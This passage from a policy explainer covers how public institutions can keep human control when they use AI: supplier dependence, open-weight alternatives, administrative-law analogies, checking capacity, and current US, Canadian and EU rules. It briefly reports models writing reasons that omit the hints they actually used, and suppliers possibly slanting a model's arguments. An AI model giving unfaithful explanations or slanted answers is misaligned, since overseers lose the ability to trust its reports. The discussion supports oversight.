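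A supplier could also change a model on purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive AI can decide which positions it will argue for, so they could gain power even if everyone has equal access to it. A model might describe the costs of regulating AI companies a little more vividly than the benefits. The regulator would find this hard to detect in any single brief, but could look for it by asking the model the same question about AI companies and, say, water companies, and comparing the answers.

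An investigator who uses a company's model to plan an inspection of that company may send the company her questions, her evidence and the weak points in her case. A contract can forbid the company to read or keep this material, but the regulator has to trust it to comply. Foreign law can also override a contract. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data the company held.

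### Alternatives and what they cost

Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, written for law firms, concludes that critical work should not depend on a single model. An institution that uses two suppliers has to test and approve both, but it can still use the best models. However, it may lose access to both suppliers at once. While Fable 5 was offline, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A European court with contracts at both companies could have lost the newest models from each. The two suppliers should therefore not both be within reach of the same government.

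Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give more protection. No order can switch off a copy on a ministry's own computers, its behaviour changes only when the ministry updates it, and staff's questions never leave the building. But the ministry has to pay for the machines and the people who run them. If two servers with the most powerful AI chips cost $700,000 and last four years, electricity and space cost $75,000 a year, and three engineers cost $450,000 a year, the total is $700,000 a year. A commercial subscription at $30 per person per month would cost $360,000 a year for 1,000 staff, so running its own model would save the ministry money only if it had more than about 1,900 staff. Heavy use would require more servers and raise that number.

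Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that open-weight models trailed the leading models by about a year, and in late 2025 that they trailed by about three months. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the leading models can handle tasks eight times as long as open-weight models can when the lag is a year, and about 1.7 times as long when it is three months. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. A government can check how these models answer questions about China, but it can't easily rule out hidden flaws.

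Governments can also build their own computers, as the UK did with Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million and has more than 5,000 AI chips. That is more than enough to run open-weight models across a civil service. Training a leading model would take far more computing power, and the biggest private data centres cost billions. Switzerland trained a fully open model, Apertus, on a public supercomputer in 2025, but it performed more like commercial models from a year or more earlier.

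The lag matters little for most official work. A model from last year can sort consultation replies, search case law or check references. An office that uses a commercial model every day can still keep a local copy of such a model as a backup.

An AI regulator has a harder choice, because a model that is a year behind may miss what the newest agents are doing. Using a model from a rival of the agents' developer reduces the conflict of interest, but not the errors that leading models share. Companies also use their newest models internally before selling them, so even a regulator with an unlimited budget could be inspecting a system more capable than any it can buy.

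## What rules could keep people in charge when institutions use AI?

Buying from two suppliers protects a ministry from losing its tools, but its officials still have to keep control of decisions. Legislatures and courts have faced a version of this problem for about a century. Legislatures give power to agencies that know far more than they do about medicines or aircraft, and then they and the courts have to make sure the agencies stick to their purpose. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that administrative law, which they developed for this, can guide institutions that hand work to AI.

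### Borrowing from administrative law

Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, draws lessons from American law. They could apply, for example, to a tool that ranks refused insurance claims so that a regulator's inspectors know which to examine first.

Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow, so Congress can't simply tell them to do what they think best. A regulator likewise shouldn't ask its AI tool to find "bad" refusals of insurance claims. It could tell the tool to rank refused claims by how much the insurer probably owes, and forbid it to consider a customer's nationality. The Court has struck down laws for lacking such a principle only in 1935, so the requirement is weak in practice. A regulator can be much stricter with software because it can test the instruction on old cases first.

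An agency needs clear authorization from Congress, not just a general instruction, to act on "major questions" of great economic or political importance. Caputo suggests that people might similarly keep certain choices for themselves, or let AI work on them only under close direction. His examples are the level at which a risk from AI becomes critical and the military use of autonomous AI. In the insurance case, people would define what counts as a wrongful refusal and decide on any fine, and the tool would only do the ranking.

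Agencies also have to give adequate reasons, as the 1983 airbag ruling showed. Courts judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, and ignore even better ones that its lawyers think of later. For each refusal it flags, the ranking tool could show the contract clause that the insurer seems to have broken, so that an inspector can look it up. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that AI will make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

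A model can write a convincing reason that played no part in its answer. In a 2025 test, Anthropic inserted hints about the answers into questions it gave two models. When the models used a hint, one mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and the other 39%. Both models are old now, but a regulator should still check a stated reason against the contract rather than trust it as an account of how the tool works. Caputo is more hopeful, and thinks researchers may learn to read models' internal workings well enough to explain an AI's decision better than anyone can explain an official's.

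A regulator could also publish its ranking criteria for comment, as agencies do with most proposed rules. Policyholders might point out that some insurers stop replying to claims instead of refusing them, which a tool that reads only refusals would miss. Caputo expects public comment to improve decisions in this way and to make them more legitimate.

Finally, judges can review a decision without understanding the science behind it. Under "hard look" review, they ask whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained its choice. A senior inspector could review a few closed cases a month in the same way, including some that the tool ranked low.

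Caputo mentions a recent change in the law that suggests a stricter test. From 1984 until 2024, American courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court then decided that judges must work out the best reading themselves. Similarly, an official who asks only whether an AI draft is reasonable will approve a brief that offers three sensible options and omits a fourth. She may notice the gap if she first asks herself what she would have proposed, but the check will take longer.

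Caputo applies these ideas mostly to decisions about AI itself. A company might use AI to research and propose the risk level that triggers a full safety evaluation, while an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal. AI could also decide where to send the company's limited number of safety testers, if it explained its choices and a person approved any large shift. He calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law doesn't fit many problems in governing AI. An especially important difference seems to be that an agency's leaders change their behaviour to avoid losing in court, while an AI tool has no such motive, so the duties have to fall on the officials who use it.

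### Ten reviewers and fifty drafts

Caputo doesn't say how much work an institution should hand over to AI. Jordan Ascher's essay, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, suggests limiting it to the amount of output that staff have time to check, which a manager can calculate.

Suppose an office has 10 reviewers who can each spend 30 hours a week checking drafts, and a proper check takes 6 hours. Together they have 300 hours, enough to check 50 drafts a week. If the AI tool produces 200, they can either spend an hour and a half on each, a quarter of the time needed, or leave 150 unread. Under Ascher's rule, the office would ask the tool for only 50.

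A team that finishes 50 drafts a week by spending 6 hours checking each AI draft would finish only 30 if it spent 10 hours writing each one itself. A faster model would not raise the 50, but cutting the check to 3 hours, for example by linking each claim to the exact passage behind it, would double it. If checking took 10 hours, the tool would save no time, and Ascher would advise against using it.

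Ascher also wants the amount of checking to match the harm a mistake could do. Suppose 10 of the week's drafts affect the substance of a rule, and a colleague gives each a second 6-hour check. Those drafts take 120 hours, which leaves time for 30 others, for a total of 40.

Sorting public comments is a harder case. An agency has to respond to every significant comment, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency misses one. To check a summary of thousands of comments, staff might have to read them all. Ascher suggests that the agency could run the tool on old consultations and compare the results with its own past analysis, or pick out comments it considers significant and see whether the new summary covers them. Both tests take much less work than a full check, but a tool that did well on old consultations might still fail on one with an unusual mass campaign. If neither test works,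 the agency may have to do without the tool.

Ascher wants reviewers to see the prompts behind a draft. Models tend to give people the answer they seem to want, so a memo that looks balanced may come from a request for arguments in favour of repeal. Staff should also ask important questions more than once, because the answers vary and disagreement between them is a useful warning. Agreement between the answers is weaker evidence that they are right, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

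None of this guarantees that officials will check drafts carefully. Ascher accepts that even those with plenty of time may approve them with little scrutiny, and quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling: "[i]f you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

### Making approval harder

Niu, who described how a ruler can sign every decision and still lose control of them, proposes restoring some friction. Because nobody can see a complex model's real aims, Niu argues, an institution should make it hard for the system to hide what it did. Niu proposes four measures, each aimed at a different way of losing control.

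Niu first wants a record of what the tool left out. With each important answer, the system would list the documents the model read, those it found but excluded, and those it cut short for lack of space, with a standard reason for each exclusion, such as "redundant" or "too old". In the earlier example, a tool chose 20 of 400 documents for a minister's brief. If the record showed that it had excluded every letter from disability groups as redundant, an official could read three of them to check whether they were, instead of relying on a random sample to reveal the problem.

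In a 2024 study that Niu cites, leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time, even though they search real legal databases. The log would help with errors of selection, but it can't list a document that the search never found or an option that nobody had written down.

Under the second measure, the software would delay approval of high-stakes decisions and make the official ask for more evidence, open the sources or write down why she agrees. This is meant to stop officials from approving drafts by default, as the later Ming emperors did.

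Third, the people who improve a system's scores shouldn't also decide whether it is safe to use. Niu's example is an American health algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It estimated how ill patients were from the cost of their care, so it gave Black patients lower priority than equally sick white patients, whose care had cost more. Outside researchers discovered this, not the people who ran the system. Niu wants a separate safety team with the power to block a release, and a record showing that it has sometimes done so. A team that has never blocked a release may have had no reason to, but it may also lack independence.

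The fourth measure makes disagreement routine. Each important draft would come with a written case against it, and someone would have to record an answer. Officials would not need courage to raise a doubt. But compulsory criticism can become a formality. In a 2001 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people who truly disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than people told to play devil's advocate. A critique from the model that wrote the draft is probably weaker still, because the model may miss the same problems again.

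### Staying able to work without the tool

Niu's measures help officials question a tool, but they don't keep up the skills that officials need to do the work without it. The ten reviewers could maintain those skills by writing some drafts themselves. If they spent a tenth of their time, or 30 hours a week, on this, they would write 3 drafts and could check 45 AI drafts in the remaining 270 hours, for a total of 48 a week instead of 50. Managers could also compare the reviewers' own drafts with the AI ones to see which options each tends to miss.

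A fallback plan needs the same practice. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, and an office that has never gone more than an afternoon without AI won't know whether it could manage that long. The plan should list which work stops first. A court, for instance, could postpone sorting old files but not urgent custody orders.

A second AI tool from another supplier can serve as a critic as well as a backup. An official could give it the same documents and ask only which options the first tool's brief left out. This takes minutes, but leading models make enough of the same errors that the check can't replace her own list of options.

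Permission to use a tool could also expire, say after two years, unless the institution shows that the tool still works and that staff can still check it. An expiry date shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop using a tool to those who want to keep it. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubled every four months, it would double six times in two years, so a test from the launch would reveal little about the newest version. But expiry dates often fail to end the permissions they apply to. The US Congress put them on 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act and made 14 of those permanent in 2006.

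### What governments already require

Some of these rules already exist. In an April 2025 memorandum, OMB, the White House budget office, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, including their access to insurance, credit or public services.

For such uses, an agency has to test the system in advance and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency also has to monitor the system, train the people who operate it, and provide a fail-safe where practicable. People affected should be able to get a timely human review and appeal "when appropriate". An agency that doesn't follow these practices must stop using the system.

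Small pilots and the intelligence agencies are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if it would increase risk overall or be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but has to renew the waiver every year and publish a summary. OMB also advises agencies to consider contract terms that prevent dependence on one supplier.

The deadline for compliance was 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results among the 28 agencies it contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on all 90 of its deployed high-impact systems and withdrew four others. The Department of Energy reclassified two systems, including Microsoft's office assistant, as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. This may have been correct, since most office work doesn't determine anyone's rights,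 but it shows that whether the requirements apply depends on how a system is classified. The Department of Transportation, which planned to write rules with Gemini, was among the agencies that had not published an updated list.

Canada's rules are broader and cover systems that make or support an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer has the final say, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to publish an impact assessment before it puts a system into use and to update the assessment when the system's functions change. The government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* says that experts must review any system rated 2 or higher on a four-level impact scale. A Government of Canada consultation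 document also refers to a contingency requirement, an official version of the fallback plan.

In the EU, data protection law has since 2018 generally barred purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, with some exceptions. The AI Act adds that people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. It also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. After a recent postponement, most of these AI Act duties will start in December 2027.

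Nearly all of these rules concern decisions about particular people. They clearly cover a tool that refuses someone a benefit, but probably not one that writes a minister's list of options, because the minister decides and the decision concerns a policy. Existing law therefore leaves out the use of AI that is hardest to check.

Some newer rules for businesses go further. California's No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect in July 2027, stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. It also bars them from using a system if a human reviewer can't independently verify its output, according to National Law Review's *From “What Could Go Wrong?” to “No Robo Bosses”*. The act is close to Ascher's principle, and it carries penalties. The state's labour commissioner, attorney general and local prosecutors can all enforce it, according to ITPro's *California bans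 firing by ‘robo boss’*. Governor Newsom also signed a law that stops lawyers from handing their core work wholly to AI.

Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect in January 2027, and the rules adopted in November include a useful one about proof. If software scores or ranks a job applicant and the employer looks at the result before deciding, the state presumes that the result influenced the decision, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). An employer who says otherwise needs evidence, such as what else the recruiter read and how much time she had. The state may not be able to enforce this soon, because a court order has paused enforcement while the federal government supports a challenge to the law, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026).

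A parliament could apply the same presumption to ministries. If an AI tool drafted the options, the ministry would have to assume that the draft shaped the choice, and it would have to record which other options its officials had considered.

### Why adding a human often doesn't work

Many of these rules rely on a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what the software does. Ben Green of the University of Michigan has argued that this often fails to protect anyone. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws in them.

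People can't provide the oversight that the policies require. They defer to wrong advice, as the radiologists in an earlier experiment did, and they also overrule good advice. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is particularly weak, since an agency can comply by having someone click a button. Some policies go further, such as Washington State's law on facial recognition, which requires "meaningful" human review, but this requirement doesn't make reviewers better at spotting errors.

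Green argues that the policies also do harm, because they make governments feel safe using tools that they would otherwise reject. When something goes wrong, he says, the blame falls on the clerk who approved the decision, not on the officials who chose the tool or the company that sold it. More recently, in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he said that overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review.

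Under California's privacy regulations, as Legal 500 summarises them, a reviewer counts as human involvement only if she understands the AI's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This excludes a clerk who simply approves whatever the AI recommends, but a reviewer can meet every condition and still be too tired or too trusting to notice a mistake.

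Green treats devices like Niu's approval step as a partial remedy at best. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such devices, including one that made people choose an answer before they saw the AI's. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these devices than when they got an explanation with the AI's answer. But they least liked the designs that helped them most, which suggests that busy officials would look for ways around them.

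His alternative moves the main check from the individual to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all, and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public and its elected representatives approved the proposal. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly criticizes American state leaders for often planning how to use AI before deciding whether to use it.

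Testing human oversight isn't difficult. The office with ten reviewers could plant errors in 50 drafts over a year and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 20, their true catch rate is probably between a quarter and just over half. The manager would then know that the reviewers miss about as many errors as they catch, or more, and could change the tool or the checking. Checking the planted drafts would take 300 hours, about one working week for the office.

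Green's plan would leave the final decision to elected representatives, who may be poorly informed or friendly to the supplier. It also depends on them sometimes saying no. Still, a council that has to vote on a tool with the test results in front of it is in a better position to say no than a clerk who has 90 seconds to overrule the tool.

### How much speed each rule gives up

The example of the ten reviewers shows roughly how much time the rules would take. The office writes 30 drafts a week without AI and can properly check 50 with it. The time for each extra check below is a guess.

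| Rule | Effect on the office |
|---|---|
| Ask for no more drafts than staff can check | 50 a week, instead of 200 that nobody has checked properly |
| Write some drafts without AI | 48 a week |
| Read the log of omitted sources, half an hour a draft | 46 a week |
| Answer a written case against each draft, an hour a draft | 43 a week |
| The last three rules together | 39 a week |
| Plant 50 errors a year | About one week's work a year |

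With all of these rules, the office would still finish 30% more drafts than without AI, but it would lose 11 of the 20 extra drafts the tool made possible. It could get some back by answering a counter-case only for drafts that contain a policy choice.

Approval delays matter much less in lawmaking, where most of the time goes to other steps. AI cut the time for the illustrative rule from 48 months to about 31, and a one-week pause at each of four approval points would add less than a month to that. Having an official spend two days writing her own list of options before she opens the AI's would also add little time, and it is probably the most valuable check on a brief.

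The same friction could make monitoring unworkable. The tool that searched 200,000 refused claims raised 13,400 alarms, and spending an hour writing a counter-case for each would keep about ten inspectors busy for a year. There is little reason to do this, since an alarm only starts an investigation. The regulator can save the formal reasons and the second opinion for the few cases where it imposes a fine.

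Public approval of each tool is slow. It happens only once per tool, but six months of hearings would be a long time for a tool that will be out of date in a year. A legislature could instead approve a use, such as ranking refused claims, and let the agency change models as long as each new one passes the same tests.

### Can rules hold when others move faster?

Niu doubts that private organisations will adopt deliberate delays on their own, because each has a reason to be quicker than its competitors. Niu therefore looks to government purchasing rules and regulation, which apply to everyone at once.

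The United States has begun to use purchasing rules in this way, though for other aims. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, has a standard clause for AI contracts that became mandatory on 19 October 2026. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports that the clause strengthens the protection of government data. It also lets the government evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content", and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries about what officials will count as ideological. A government can use a contract clause to make suppliers log omitted sources, but it can also use one to push their models towards its own opinions.

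Public bodies face less competition than companies do. An insurance regulator that takes a week longer over a fine doesn't lose policyholders to another regulator. The pressure on them comes from growing caseloads and from their budgets. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable", because "we just don't have the resources anymore", according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He would let AI agents work alone only with minimal access and under continuous monitoring. At the same event an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop. But any rule that depends on people's time will weaken when a government dismisses them.

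Losing reviewers weakens Ascher's limit most. If the office loses five of its ten reviewers, it should ask for 25 drafts a week instead of 50, but that is when managers most want AI to make up the difference. A law setting a minimum checking time per document would at least make the shortage of reviewers visible.

The rules mostly don't apply where governments do compete directly. OMB's minimum practices leave out the intelligence agencies, and the EU's AI Act excludes military uses. Governments fear that a rival will act while they deliberate, and one country's purchasing rules can't remove that fear. Caputo's list of matters that people must decide would be most valuable in these areas, but also hardest to enforce.

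A law could let an agency skip a check in an emergency for, say, 60 days, as long as it keeps the logs and reviews its decisions afterwards. American agencies did something similar with many of their pandemic rules, which they issued before asking for comments. Officials might describe ordinary pressure as a crisis, so someone outside the agency should decide when the exemption ends.

Rules probably last longest when someone outside the institution has a reason to enforce them and the evidence to do so. A policyholder who loses an appeal will want the log that shows which documents the AI tool ignored, and a court can order the agency to produce it. Outsiders usually can't check a list of policy options that AI helped draft for a minister, because governments usually keep that advice confidential. But British ministries already publish the options they considered for many new regulations.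 Parliament could require them to also state who drafted the list and whether an official wrote their own before seeing the AI's.
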